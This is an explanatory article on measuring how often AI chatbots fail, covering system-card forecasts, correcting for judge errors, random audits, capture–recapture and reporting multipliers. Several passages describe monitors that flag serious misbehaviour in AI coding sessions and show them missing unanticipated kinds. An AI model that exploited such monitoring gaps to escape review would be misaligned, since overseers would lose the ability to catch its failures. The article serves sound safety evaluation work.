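In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the April card's 56 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers the two cards' estimates not comparable because it changed its procedure so much in between.

For the July card, OpenAI ran both models through the new procedure, which allows a better comparison. It expected about as many violations from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5. The only statistically significant changes were a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and a fall in disallowed mental-health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. A test that could detect those shifts would almost certainly have detected a sixfold fall in harassment. GPT-5.5's harassment rate under the new procedure must therefore have been far below 56, and most of the apparent improvement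 came from changes in the measurement or the sampled traffic.

Even the two significant changes are weak evidence. OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm for each category and didn't adjust for testing several categories. With ten of them, chance alone would produce about one significant change.

Most of the safety scores in OpenAI's cards come from prompts that OpenAI picked because earlier models had handled them badly, so they don't measure failure rates in ordinary traffic. On those prompts, GPT-5.5 violated the harassment policy in 17.8% of its answers, about 300 times the rate the same card forecast for ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for updated versions of the models, reported only this kind of score for disallowed content. One of the new models did significantly worse than its predecessor on a difficult self-harm test, but OpenAI saw no increase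 in bad self-harm responses when it tried the model on live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, repeats the warning that error rates on difficult prompts don't represent average traffic. It also reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Regenerating coding tasks is harder than regenerating chat, because a model with real tools could delete real files during the test. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When that model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, and past tool responses, a GPT-5.4 judge could no longer distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones.

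None of these figures measures how often ordinary answers contain a factual mistake. The "fabricated facts" category covers only cases in which the model's reasoning indicates that the information isn't true, so it leaves out honest mistakes, which are probably far more common. OpenAI publishes hallucination rates, for example in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), but it measures them on prompts selected to provoke hallucinations, including conversations that users had flagged. It states that these rates don't reflect how often hallucinations occur in use.

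### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge makes two kinds of mistake: it misses real failures and it flags good answers. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good answers that it leaves alone. If p is the true failure rate, then

flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

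Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests, under the name Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose a judge flags 2% of answers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Then

(0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.79 ≈ 1.3%

In 100,000 answers, about 1,266 would be real failures. The judge would flag 1,013 of them, along with 987 good answers. Nearly half of its 2,000 flags would therefore be wrong, even though it judges 99% of good answers correctly.

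The correction depends heavily on the specificity. With the same 2% of answers flagged and the same sensitivity:

| Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.9% |
| 99.0% | 1.3% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% |
| 98.0% | 0% |

A specificity below 98% would give a negative failure rate, which would show that the judge's measured specificity was wrong. Sensitivity matters less here. Lowering it from 80% to 60% would raise the corrected rate only from 1.3% to 1.7%.

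A judge's sensitivity and specificity also aren't fixed, because they depend on the text being judged. GPT-5.5 appeared to do worse than GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's difficult prompts about hate, but OpenAI found that the score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. Fabricated facts also seemed to become more common with GPT-5.5 in the estimates from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, but OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details causes false alarms, and may cause more of them for one model than the other. Correcting both models' rates with the same specificity would then make a difference in false alarms look like a change in behaviour.

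Measuring the judge's sensitivity requires a set of known failures. OpenAI tested the monitor that reads its internal coding sessions on 21 real sessions it had labelled as serious misbehaviour. The monitor rated these as serious 97.6% of the time, but it rated 63 borderline sessions as serious only 69% of the time. OpenAI then removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions to imitate an unanticipated kind of failure. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least a moderate rating, but it rated fewer than half as serious. Reviewers mainly read the sessions rated serious. Sensitivity measured on familiar failures therefore probably overstates sensitivity to new ones.

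### Harms that are rare

As a harm becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the judge's flags. Suppose a harm occurs in 0.05% of answers, close to the April forecast for harassment, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. In 100,000 answers, there are 50 real cases, and the judge flags 40 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 99,950 harmless answers, so 40 of the 140 flags, or 29%, are real. With a specificity of 99%, the share would be about 4%.

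Human reviewers can remove the false alarms by reading the 140 flagged answers, which takes about 12 hours at five minutes each. Dividing the 40 confirmed cases by the judge's sensitivity of 80% then gives the correct total of 50. This leaves uncertainty about the ten cases the judge missed, because they are among 99,860 unflagged answers, and a reviewer who read a random 1,000 of those would probably find none.

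A sample with no failures only limits how high the true rate could be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n. With zero cases in 1,000 checks, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 cases a month for the invented company. The same rule applies to testing the judge. If it raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless answers, its specificity could still be as low as 99.9%, the level at which 71% of the flags in the example were false.

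To estimate a rate and not just an upper limit, reviewers need to find some cases. Thirty is a reasonable target, although chance alone would still leave a range of about 20 to 43. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers, finding 30 cases takes about 300,000 checks. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of reading, so a judge has to do most of it. With the sensitivity and specificity above, the judge would catch 24 of the 30 cases and wrongly flag about 300 other answers.

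Williams and colleagues did a similar calculation for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would spot any new kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. They could then rule out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 answers. Their audit found no new kinds for GPT-5.4. OpenAI puts the limit of the method at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

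#### Sampling where the harm is likely

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where harm is likely, then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose 5% of the invented company's answers concern medicines, and these answers account for 80% of the cases of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers overall. The harm then occurs in about one in 625 answers about medicines, so finding 30 cases there takes about 19,000 checks instead of 300,000. The company then weights each group's rate by its real share of traffic to estimate the overall rate.

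If reviewers check 20,000 of the other 95% of answers and find no harmful ones, the harm rate among those answers could still be 3 in 20,000, which is higher than the overall rate they set out to measure. Sampling this way saves work only if the company already has good evidence about where the harm occurs.

Users' reactions seem to be a weak guide to which conversations contain failures. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These were about twice as likely to contain violations of its published rules for model behaviour. Checking only these conversations would roughly halve the number of checks needed to find each violation, a small reduction compared with the sixteenfold one in the medicines example.

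### Signs of mental-health crisis among ChatGPT users

The best-known estimates of this kind concern users' mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the shares of weekly users and of messages that showed signs of three kinds of problems.

| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
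| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For every 100 million weekly users, these shares correspond to 70,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 150,000 with signs of suicidal planning. The groups overlap, so their sizes can't be added. The suicide figure for users includes only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones.

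These numbers could be too high. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and it compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. False alarms add up quickly when OpenAI counts people rather than messages, because each person can send many messages. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, then over a week it would wrongly flag 0.5% of the people who send 50 messages, seven times the published share for psychosis and mania. OpenAI's system must do better than that, but the company didn't publish its error rates. The numbers could also be too low, because people in a crisis may not write anything that shows it, and the system misses some of those who do.

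There is also no firm standard to test the judge against. When clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. They were rating the responses, not the users' condition, but deciding from a chat whether someone is manic is probably no easier. OpenAI expects the estimates to change, perhaps materially, as its definitions and methods develop.

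OpenAI's figures aren't failure rates, because they describe users and a person in crisis may get a good answer. OpenAI also estimated that its latest model gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards on psychosis and mania, but that can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how common such responses were before the change. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. OpenAI correctly points out that mental distress exists in every society, but a comparison with similar people who don't use ChatGPT would be much better evidence of its effect.

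Measured rates depend heavily on definitions. In October 2025, signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages. In July 2026, 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were forecast to break OpenAI's mental-health rules. If both figures used the same definitions and units, the model would be breaking those rules twice as often as users showed signs of psychosis or mania. More likely, the later category is broader, or false alarms make up a good part of it.

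Outsiders can't settle these questions because they generally have no access to real conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a public substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. That is accurate enough for a rough estimate of how common a behaviour is, but not for checking whether a rate of 0.07% should be 0.03%.

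### Conversations and harms outside the sample

A random sample represents only the traffic it is drawn from. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, everyone who reaches the models through other companies' software, Temporary Chats, and conversations with attached files. Someone asking about an embarrassing illness or a legal problem may be especially likely to use a Temporary Chat, and many errors about documents will happen in conversations with attachments. A larger sample of the remaining traffic wouldn't reveal anything about either kind of conversation.

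The simulation also stops after one new answer, so it can miss harm that builds up over months, and it can't show how the user would have replied to the new model. Williams and colleagues found in early tests that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates, but those estimates were for misbehaviour that a judge could identify in one answer.

Even a complete record of a conversation doesn't show what happened afterwards. A judge can identify wrong advice about a lease, for example, but can't determine whether the user followed it or what the consequences were.

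Some answers can't be checked from the conversation alone. For its hallucination tests, OpenAI gives the judge web access, which helps it check a date or a citation but not a claim about the user's own life or work. An LLM judge that saw only the draft note in the emergency department study would have had no basis for flagging the invented splint.

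## Estimating the failure rate from reports and a random check

The invented company could estimate its failure rate from a random sample of answers and ignore its thumbs-downs. But it already has these reports, and they cost little to collect, so it wants to know what they can add to the sample.

On their own, reports can't give a failure rate, and collecting more of them doesn't help. Suppose every failure has the same chance π of ending as a confirmed report, where π is the reporting fraction. If failures occur independently, the monthly number of confirmed reports follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how counts of independent events vary by chance. Its mean is

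N·p·π = 1,000,000 × 3.2% × 6.25% = 2,000

The company knows N, so it can work out that p·π is 0.2%. A year of reports, about 24,000 of them, would pin down that product to within about 1.3%, but they would fit a failure rate of 0.8% with π at 25% exactly as well as a rate of 20% with π at 1%. Statisticians call p and π *unidentifiable* here, because no amount of the same data can separate them. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) makes the same point about tuberculosis in Brazil, where a lot of disease with poor reporting can produce the same count as a little disease with good reporting.

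Any estimate of p therefore needs outside information about the failures that nobody reported.

### Borrowing a multiplier

The easiest option is to borrow an estimate of π from drug safety. The median underreporting rate there is 94%, which implies that π is 6%, and dividing 2,000 by 6% gives 33,300 failures. This is close to the true 32,000 only because the invented reporting fraction is near the one implied by the median. The quartiles of the same studies, 82% and 98%, give 11,100 and 100,000 failures, or a failure rate between 1.1% and 10%. Half of the studies fall outside that range.

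Multipliers don't transfer well between similar products either. Contreras-Salinas and colleagues used the same formula for two eye medicines from one company, and the multipliers differed by a factor of 1.7. They suggest that reactions to the artificial tears were milder, so patients had less reason to report them. A multiplier from a coding assistant could be just as wrong for a medical one. Last year's multiplier for the same product may also be out of date, as the doubling of German drug reports in 2018 showed.

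Researchers already use correction factors of this kind on language models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) counts the words or parts of words that an automatic detector flags as hallucinated. It multiplies the count by the detector's precision (the share of flags that are right), divides by its recall (the share of hallucinations it finds), and then divides by the length of all the text. The first two steps also work for the company's thumbs-downs:

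4,000 × 50% ÷ 6.25% = 32,000 failures

The paper uses separate precision and recall values for each language. A developer can measure a detector's recall on text with known hallucinations. For user reports, recall is the reporting fraction, which a company can't measure without finding failures that users didn't report.

Even the right multiplier exaggerates chance variation. Monthly reports with a mean of 2,000 have a standard deviation of about 45, and multiplying by 16 raises it to about 720. The true number of failures would have a standard deviation of only about 180. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025), a paper on reconstructing epidemics, treats dividing by the reporting probability as a naive correction even when that probability is exactly right.

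### Checking unreported answers

The company can measure its own multiplier by checking some of the answers that nobody reported. Of its 1,000,000 answers, 996,000 have no thumbs-down. Reviewers pick 2,000 of these at random and find 60 errors, or 3.0%. The company assumes that the same share of all unreported answers is wrong and adds the confirmed reports:

2,000 + 3.0% × 996,000 = 2,000 + 29,880 = 31,880

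The estimated failure rate is 3.2%. The number of errors in the sample depends on chance, so the 95% range for the total is roughly 24,400 to 39,300 failures. Dividing the total by the 2,000 confirmed reports gives a multiplier of about 16, with a range of 12 to 20.

The estimate requires random selection. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which applies audits to model outputs, distinguishes what can be proved from the checked labels from what can be estimated with a random sample. The company's reviewers have found 2,060 failures and haven't looked at 994,000 answers. Without random selection, they can conclude only that between 0.2% and 99.6% of answers are wrong.

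Epidemiologists use the same design to count disease. In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) combine reports with a random sample, which they call the "anchor stream". They apply it to breast cancer patients in Atlanta, where hospitals report some recurrences and staff review the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients. The reports can come from a very unrepresentative group because they only add known cases to the total, and the random sample is used to estimate the cases among everyone else.

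#### How much the reports add

Reports can narrow the range of an estimate from a random check if they cover a large share of the cases. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) illustrates this with a simulated community of 500 people, 100 of whom have a disease. People with symptoms are more likely to get tested. Of the 157 people who get tested, 32.5% are positive, which would imply 162 cases if they were typical of the community. A random sample of 50 people gives an estimate of 110 cases. Combining the random sample with the other test results gives a similar estimate with a narrower range.

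In that simulation, testing had already found about half of the cases, whereas the company's reports cover only 6% of its failures, so they barely help. Checking a random sample of 2,000 from all answers would give an estimate of total failures with a margin of about ±7,700, and adding the reports would reduce that to ±7,400. If users reported half of all failures, the margin would shrink to about ±5,400. At realistic reporting fractions, the estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on the random check.

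The company can therefore review only a sample of the reports. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts the design to unconfirmed reports by multiplying their number by the share that are real. Ge and colleagues estimate that share from reported patients who also appear in the random sample. A random sample of 2,000 of the company's million answers would include only about eight with a thumbs-down, too few to estimate the share well, so the company needs a separate sample of reports. If it reviews a random 400 of its 4,000 thumbs-downs and confirms 200, it can estimate that about 2,000 are real, give or take 200. That error is small next to ±7,400, and reviewing 400 reports instead of 4,000 saves 300 hours at five minutes a report.

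The same paper explains how to combine several kinds of report. The company can put thumbs-downs, support tickets and emails in one list and count an answer as reported if it's on the list. This works whether or not the people who write tickets also press thumbs-down, but the company has to match each ticket to an answer to avoid counting the same failure twice.

The estimate assumes the reviewers are right. If they missed one error in five, they should have found 75 errors instead of 60, and the total would be about 39,400. The correction for a judge's mistakes also works for human reviewers, but it requires measuring how often they miss errors.

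#### When the check finds only a few errors

*TensorBound* (2026) collected reports of a particular kind of bug in the software that prepares and runs AI models. Two reviewers read 600 of the 6,729 records that were initially excluded and found four that belonged in the collection. Scaling up to all 6,729 gives an estimate of 45 missed cases, with a 95% range of 14 to 111. The final collection held 264 confirmed cases, so it contained about 85% of the total, though the true share could be from 70% to 95%.

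The upper end of the range for missed cases is eight times the lower end. For the company's range, which comes from 60 errors, it is only 1.6 times the lower end. The relative width of a range depends far more on the number of errors found than on the number of answers checked.

#### An easier button

Suppose the company makes the thumbs-down button larger, and all reports double while the model stays the same. Users submit 8,000 thumbs-downs, and reviewers confirm 4,000 of them. With the old multiplier of 16, the company would estimate 64,000 failures and conclude that its model was failing twice as often.

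A new check would avoid this error. The 992,000 answers without a thumbs-down now contain 28,000 failures, so a random 2,000 should contain about 56. The estimate is then

4,000 + 2.8% × 992,000 ≈ 31,800

The multiplier has fallen to 8. The company has to repeat the check after any change that could affect reporting, and at regular intervals to catch changes it doesn't know about, such as a newspaper story or a new group of users. Checking 500 answers a week gives a monthly estimate about as precise as checking 2,000 at the end of the month, and can reveal a large change sooner.

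### Comparing two lists

*Capture–recapture* uses two incomplete lists instead of a random sample. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch. If a tenth of the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake. The estimated total is the size of the first catch multiplied by the size of the second, divided by the number of fish caught both times.

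For the company, one list is its 2,000 confirmed reports. Suppose an LLM judge reads every answer, reviewers remove its false alarms, and 10,000 real failures remain. If 1,000 failures are on both lists, the estimate is

2,000 × 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 20,000

The true number of failures is 32,000. The judge found half of the reported failures but only 31% of all failures, and the method assumes that these shares are equal. If the lists had been independent, 625 failures would have appeared on both, and the estimate would have been correct.

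Researchers often apply Chapman's formula, a slight adjustment that reduces bias in small samples. Here it gives about the same total, with a 95% range of roughly 19,200 to 20,800. The range reflects only chance, so more data would narrow it around a total that is still wrong.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a real example with text. Out of 2,000 prediction markets, a search by keyword flagged 49 and a search by meaning flagged 56, with 30 flagged by both. Chapman's formula gave a total of 91, with a range of 78 to 104. The paper treats this result as a diagnostic and not as an estimate of the total, because the formula gives too low a total when the two searches depend on each other.

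#### Why the estimate is too low

In the company's case, the two lists overlap too much because some failures are easy for both users and the judge to spot. Of the 32,000 failures, 8,000 are misread questions and 24,000 are confident factual errors. Users reported 20% of the misread questions and under 2% of the factual errors. Suppose that the judge found 57% of the misread questions and 23% of the factual errors, and that the lists are unrelated within each kind of failure.

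| Kind of failure | Reported | Found by the judge | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread questions | 1,600 | 4,545 | 909 | 8,000 |
| Factual errors | 400 | 5,455 | 91 | about 24,000 |
| All failures, without separating them | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Separate estimates for the two kinds add up to exactly the right total only because the example has no differences within each kind. In practice, an invented court case is easier to spot than a date that is off by a year, so the company would need to separate those too.

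Differences between failures cause this bias only if they affect both lists. In *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022) estimated how many kidney injuries drugs caused among patients at a French hospital in six months. They found 445 by searching discharge data and patient records, and 36 in the national database of reported drug reactions. Since 27 were on both lists, the estimated total was 593, of which the database contained 6.1%. The database contained 3.0% of the injuries that began in the hospital and 10.5% of those that began before the patient arrived.

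Although those shares differ by a factor of 3.5, estimating the two groups separately barely changes the total. The estimates, 364 and 237, add up to 601. The record search found about three-quarters of the reported cases in each group, so its chance of finding a case hardly depended on where the injury began.

Severity is more worrying because more than half of the reported injuries were in the most severe grade, compared with 17.7% of those found only in the record search. If severe injuries are also easier to find in hospital records, the estimate of 593 is too low. Rey and colleagues considered the two sources independent because the department that compiles the discharge data doesn't usually report drug reactions, but they couldn't test this statistically with only two lists. The small overlap is also a problem. For injuries that began in the hospital, only eight cases appeared in both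 sources, and the published range for the total starts at 235, below the 268 cases the two sources had already found between them.

An LLM judge can systematically miss some kinds of failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge monitoring AI agents that handled transactions. The judge caught less than a quarter of the recurring problems that human reviewers confirmed, and none of the nine in one batch. Its comments often mentioned these problems, but its scoring categories didn't cover them. Any such failures that users also overlook appear on neither list, so the estimate stays the same however many there are.

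Lists can also overlap too little. If the company removes reported conversations before the judge reads the rest, the lists have nothing in common and the formula divides by zero. When the overlap is too small but not zero, the estimated total is too high. In public health, the usual worry is too much overlap. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the doctors who code hospital diagnoses often also notify the other registers. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives a similar example from Norway, where a doctor is more likely to record a death as work-related if the police and the labour inspectorate already know about it.

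Some researchers use an alternative formula, *Chao's lower bound*, which *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* describes as less sensitive to dependence between lists. In its usual form for two lists, it takes the number of cases that are on only one list, squares it and divides by four times the overlap, then adds the cases already found. The company would get

10,000² ÷ (4 × 1,000) + 11,000 = 36,000

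This estimate is closer to 32,000, but it is too high to be a lower bound. The formula assumes a failure is equally likely to appear on each list, but the judge's list is five times as long.

#### Adding a third list

Data from only two lists can't show whether the lists are related. The review of French databases therefore recommends using at least three lists, though only one study it covered had used three. Researchers often analyse data from three or more lists with a *log-linear model*, which can allow each pair of lists to overlap more or less than chance would predict.

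Suppose the company adds a list of failures that users corrected in the chat. Users corrected 30% of misread questions and 2% of factual errors. Within each kind of failure, whether a failure is on this list is again independent of whether it is on the others.

| Where the failure appears | Failures |
|---|---|
| Reports only | 787 |
| Judge only | 7,802 |
| Corrections only | 1,194 |
| Reports and judge | 725 |
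| Reports and corrections | 213 |
| Judge and corrections | 1,198 |
| All three | 275 |
| None | unknown |

To fill in the last row, the model assumes that the association between any two lists is equally strong among failures that are on the third list and those that aren't. Statisticians call this "no highest-order interaction". The number of unseen failures is then the count for all three lists multiplied by the three single-list counts, divided by the three counts for pairs:

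(275 × 787 × 7,802 × 1,194) ÷ (725 × 213 × 1,198) ≈ 10,900

Adding the 12,194 failures already found gives about 23,100. That is better than 20,000 but still far below 32,000, because all three lists tend to include the same easy-to-find failures.

The company couldn't discover this from the table. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that the assumption places no restriction on the observed counts, so any seven numbers would fit it. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes another common approach of measuring the features that affect capture and assuming that the lists are unrelated among cases with the same features. This assumption is stricter, but it can work well when the features are the right ones, as the separate estimates for misread questions and factual errors show. *Invasive Pneumococcal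 Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* combines the approaches by modelling the overlap between pairs of sources and adjusting for year, place, age and sex.

The company can guarantee that two lists are unrelated by making one of them a random sample, as in the check of unreported answers. It should then use the formula for that check, which has a margin of ±7,400, instead of Chapman's. A random 2,000 answers would include only about four reported failures, and with an overlap that small, Chapman's formula would have a margin of about ±20,000.

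### Modelling the reporting process

Statistical models can estimate failures and reporting together if they include outside information about either. Stoner and colleagues did this for tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil between 2012 and 2014. Their model treats the true number of cases in each region as a Poisson count and the recorded number as the part the health system detected. They used unemployment, urbanisation, crowding and the indigenous share of the population to predict true cases. To predict reporting, they used the share of patients who started treatment within a day, as a sign of how well the local programme worked.

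These predictors can show where reporting is better or worse, but not the overall reporting rate. To help estimate it, the researchers used a *prior*, a range of plausible values chosen before the analysis. They based it on World Health Organization estimates that Brazil had detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in the three years. The researchers estimated that cases in the regions slowest to start treatment were about two-thirds as likely to be reported as those in the fastest, and that tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year.

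The corrected totals depend on the prior. In simulations, the model's ranges usually contained the true counts unless the prior was both confident and far from the truth. Stoner and colleagues warn that if the prior is wildly wrong, the corrected counts will probably be wrong too. The model fitted the recorded counts well, but that is weak evidence for the totals, because a lower reporting rate with more cases would fit the same records.

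With a prior that users report 4% to 10% of failures, the company would estimate between 20,000 and 50,000 failures from its 2,000 reports. More reports would hardly narrow that range. The random check could provide a better prior, since it puts the reporting fraction between 5.1% and 8.2%. The company could also find a group that reports every failure, such as testers who check every answer, and analyse its reports alongside those of ordinary users. However, testers may ask different questions and so see different failures.

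The estimate also depends on the choice of predictors. The Brazilian study found that the statistical model can't automatically distinguish predictors that affect true cases from those that affect reporting. If programmers send more reports than other users, the assistant may be worse at programming, or programmers may be better at spotting errors. The analyst has to decide which explanation to build into the model, and the estimated failure rate for programming depends on that decision.

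### Several reports of one problem

City governments receive many reports of the same fallen tree or broken hydrant. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses these duplicates to estimate how quickly residents report problems. The first report shows that a problem exists. The researchers then count further reports until the city inspects the problem or a fixed period ends. Dividing the total number of further reports by the total time over which they were counted gives the reporting rate, and one divided by that rate is the average delay before a first report.

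They analysed about 223,000 requests concerning New York's street trees. For an average-sized tree in poor condition that posed a hazard, the estimated reporting delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a less urgent problem with roots or pavements, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Chicago residents also reported urgent problems faster, and open fire hydrants fastest of all.

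The researchers checked the predicted delays against a storm in August 2020, because they knew roughly when the damage had occurred. Across 30 groups of incidents sorted by predicted delay, the average actual and predicted delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is better at comparing kinds of problem than at predicting a single delay. The model also treats about two-thirds of tree incidents as unable to draw a second report, so most of the information comes from the remaining third.

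The method requires different people to encounter the same problem and report it independently. Liu and colleagues say it works mainly for public incidents, not private ones such as bed bugs in a flat.

Usually only one person sees a chatbot's wrong answer. If that person presses thumbs-down and then writes to support, the two reports aren't independent. The New York study filtered out repeat reports by the same caller for this reason. Some failures have several witnesses, such as a wrong answer that a chatbot posts in a group conversation or on a public page, but those are a small and unusual part of the company's traffic.

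Duplicates could still help the company study recurring faults. Liu and colleagues mention software bugs as a possible use, and a language model can make the same mistake for thousands of people. Suppose users have reported 40 such faults, and the company follows each for 30 days after the first report. If 60 further reports arrive in total, each fault gets one about every 20 days on average. At that rate, a fault that lasts 60 days would have a 5% chance of going unreported.

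That 5% is probably too low. Every fault in the calculation had at least one report, so faults that few users encounter or recognise are mostly missing from it. Reports of a recurring fault may also influence each other, because a popular post can prompt hundreds of people to complain. Even a correct estimate would only give the number of faults, so to get a failure rate the company would have to search its logs for every answer each fault affected.

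### Separate estimates for different groups

The overall multiplier of 16 gives the right total for the company but badly wrong totals for each kind of failure. Multiplying the 1,600 reported misread questions by 16 gives 25,600 instead of 8,000, and multiplying the 400 reported factual errors by 16 gives 6,400 instead of 24,000.

Reviewers can correct this without checking more answers if they record the kind of error they find. Of the 60 errors in unreported answers, about 13 should be misread questions and 47 factual errors. Scaling these up and adding the reports gives 8,100 misread questions and 23,800 factual errors, with multipliers of about 5 and 60. The uncertainty ranges for the multipliers are wide, about 3 to 7 and 43 to 76, but far enough apart to show that the two kinds of error need separate multipliers.

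Before anyone checks the answers, the company can also group them by something it already knows, such as topic, language or customer type. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* groups model outputs by their reported confidence, which needn't be accurate because it only determines the group. Reviewers check a random sample from each group, and the overall rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of all outputs.

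Suppose business customers receive 100,000 of the company's answers and consumers receive 900,000. Reviewers check 1,000 answers from each group and find 10 errors for businesses (1%) and 34 for consumers (3.4%). The overall rate is

10% × 1% + 90% × 3.4% ≈ 3.2%

A simple average of the two would give 2.2%. Suppose that businesses sent 400 of the 2,000 confirmed reports. That is 0.4% of their answers, compared with 0.18% for consumers. Judging from the reports, the assistant fails businesses more than twice as often as consumers, although it actually fails consumers more than three times as often as businesses. A company that prioritized fixes by report rate would therefore neglect consumers. In New York, the estimated median time from the start of a highest-risk tree problem to its resolution was about two days in Manhattan and about 14 in Queens, partly because problems in Queens were reported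 more slowly.

If the company uses an LLM judge for the check, the judge's error rates may also differ between groups. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore estimates them separately for each group, along with the failure rate, before combining the results. But using more groups leaves fewer errors in each. Spreading 2,000 checks over ten topics would yield about six errors per topic, a count compatible with true averages from 2 to 13.

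#### Frequent errors and rare harms

The random check is the best way to estimate the rate of errors that occur in about 1% of answers or more. It needs a few thousand answers and no assumption about who reports errors. Reports still help the company find examples, and the measured multiplier can provide a rough estimate between checks.

The same check is almost useless for a rare harm. Suppose 100 of the million answers give dangerous medical advice and users report 20 of them. Reviewers who check 2,000 unreported answers have an 85% chance of finding none of the other 80, in which case the company would estimate a total of 20. If they find one, it counts as 498 cases, and the estimate becomes 518.

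For such harms, the company should first have a judge and human reviewers search medical conversations, where the harms are likely, and then compare the results with the reports. If the judge finds 40 of the 100 cases and 14 of them are also among the 20 reported, capture–recapture gives an estimate of 57 cases in total. That is too low, because obvious cases are more likely to appear on both lists, but it is more informative than the 20 reports alone. The estimate can serve as a rough minimum, as long as the company's procedures don't keep reported cases off the judge's list.

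A developer can also forecast rare harms without any reports. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each prompt in a set is to produce a particular behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability rises predictably as the set grows, so they could forecast the emergence of such behaviours across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

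That requires somebody to name the harm in advance. For kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, the *Good–Turing* method estimates the chance that the next answer will contain a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of answers checked. If four kinds of error each appeared once among the company's 2,000 checked answers, the chance is about 0.2%, or some 2,000 answers a month. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often testers look at it, so they can keep testing until the limit falls below a chosen level.

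## Using reports to detect changes and compare models

A team can use reports to tell whether its model got worse without knowing the failure rate. If users report one in sixteen failures both before and after a change, a doubling of confirmed reports means that failures doubled, and the team doesn't need to know the reporting fraction. The same is true when comparing two models. Both comparisons require the reporting fraction to be the same in the two periods or for the two models, and it often isn't.

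### What people complain about

Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a drug, so they compare the mix of reports across drugs. A reaction deserves a closer look if it makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. This method, called *disproportionality analysis*, works the same way for language models. In this invented example, users have sent 2,000 reports about model A and 3,000 about model B.

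| | Invented citations | Other complaints | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 1,880 | 2,000 |
| Model B | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* divides one share by the other:

(120 / 2,000) ÷ (60 / 3,000) = 6% ÷ 2% = 3.0

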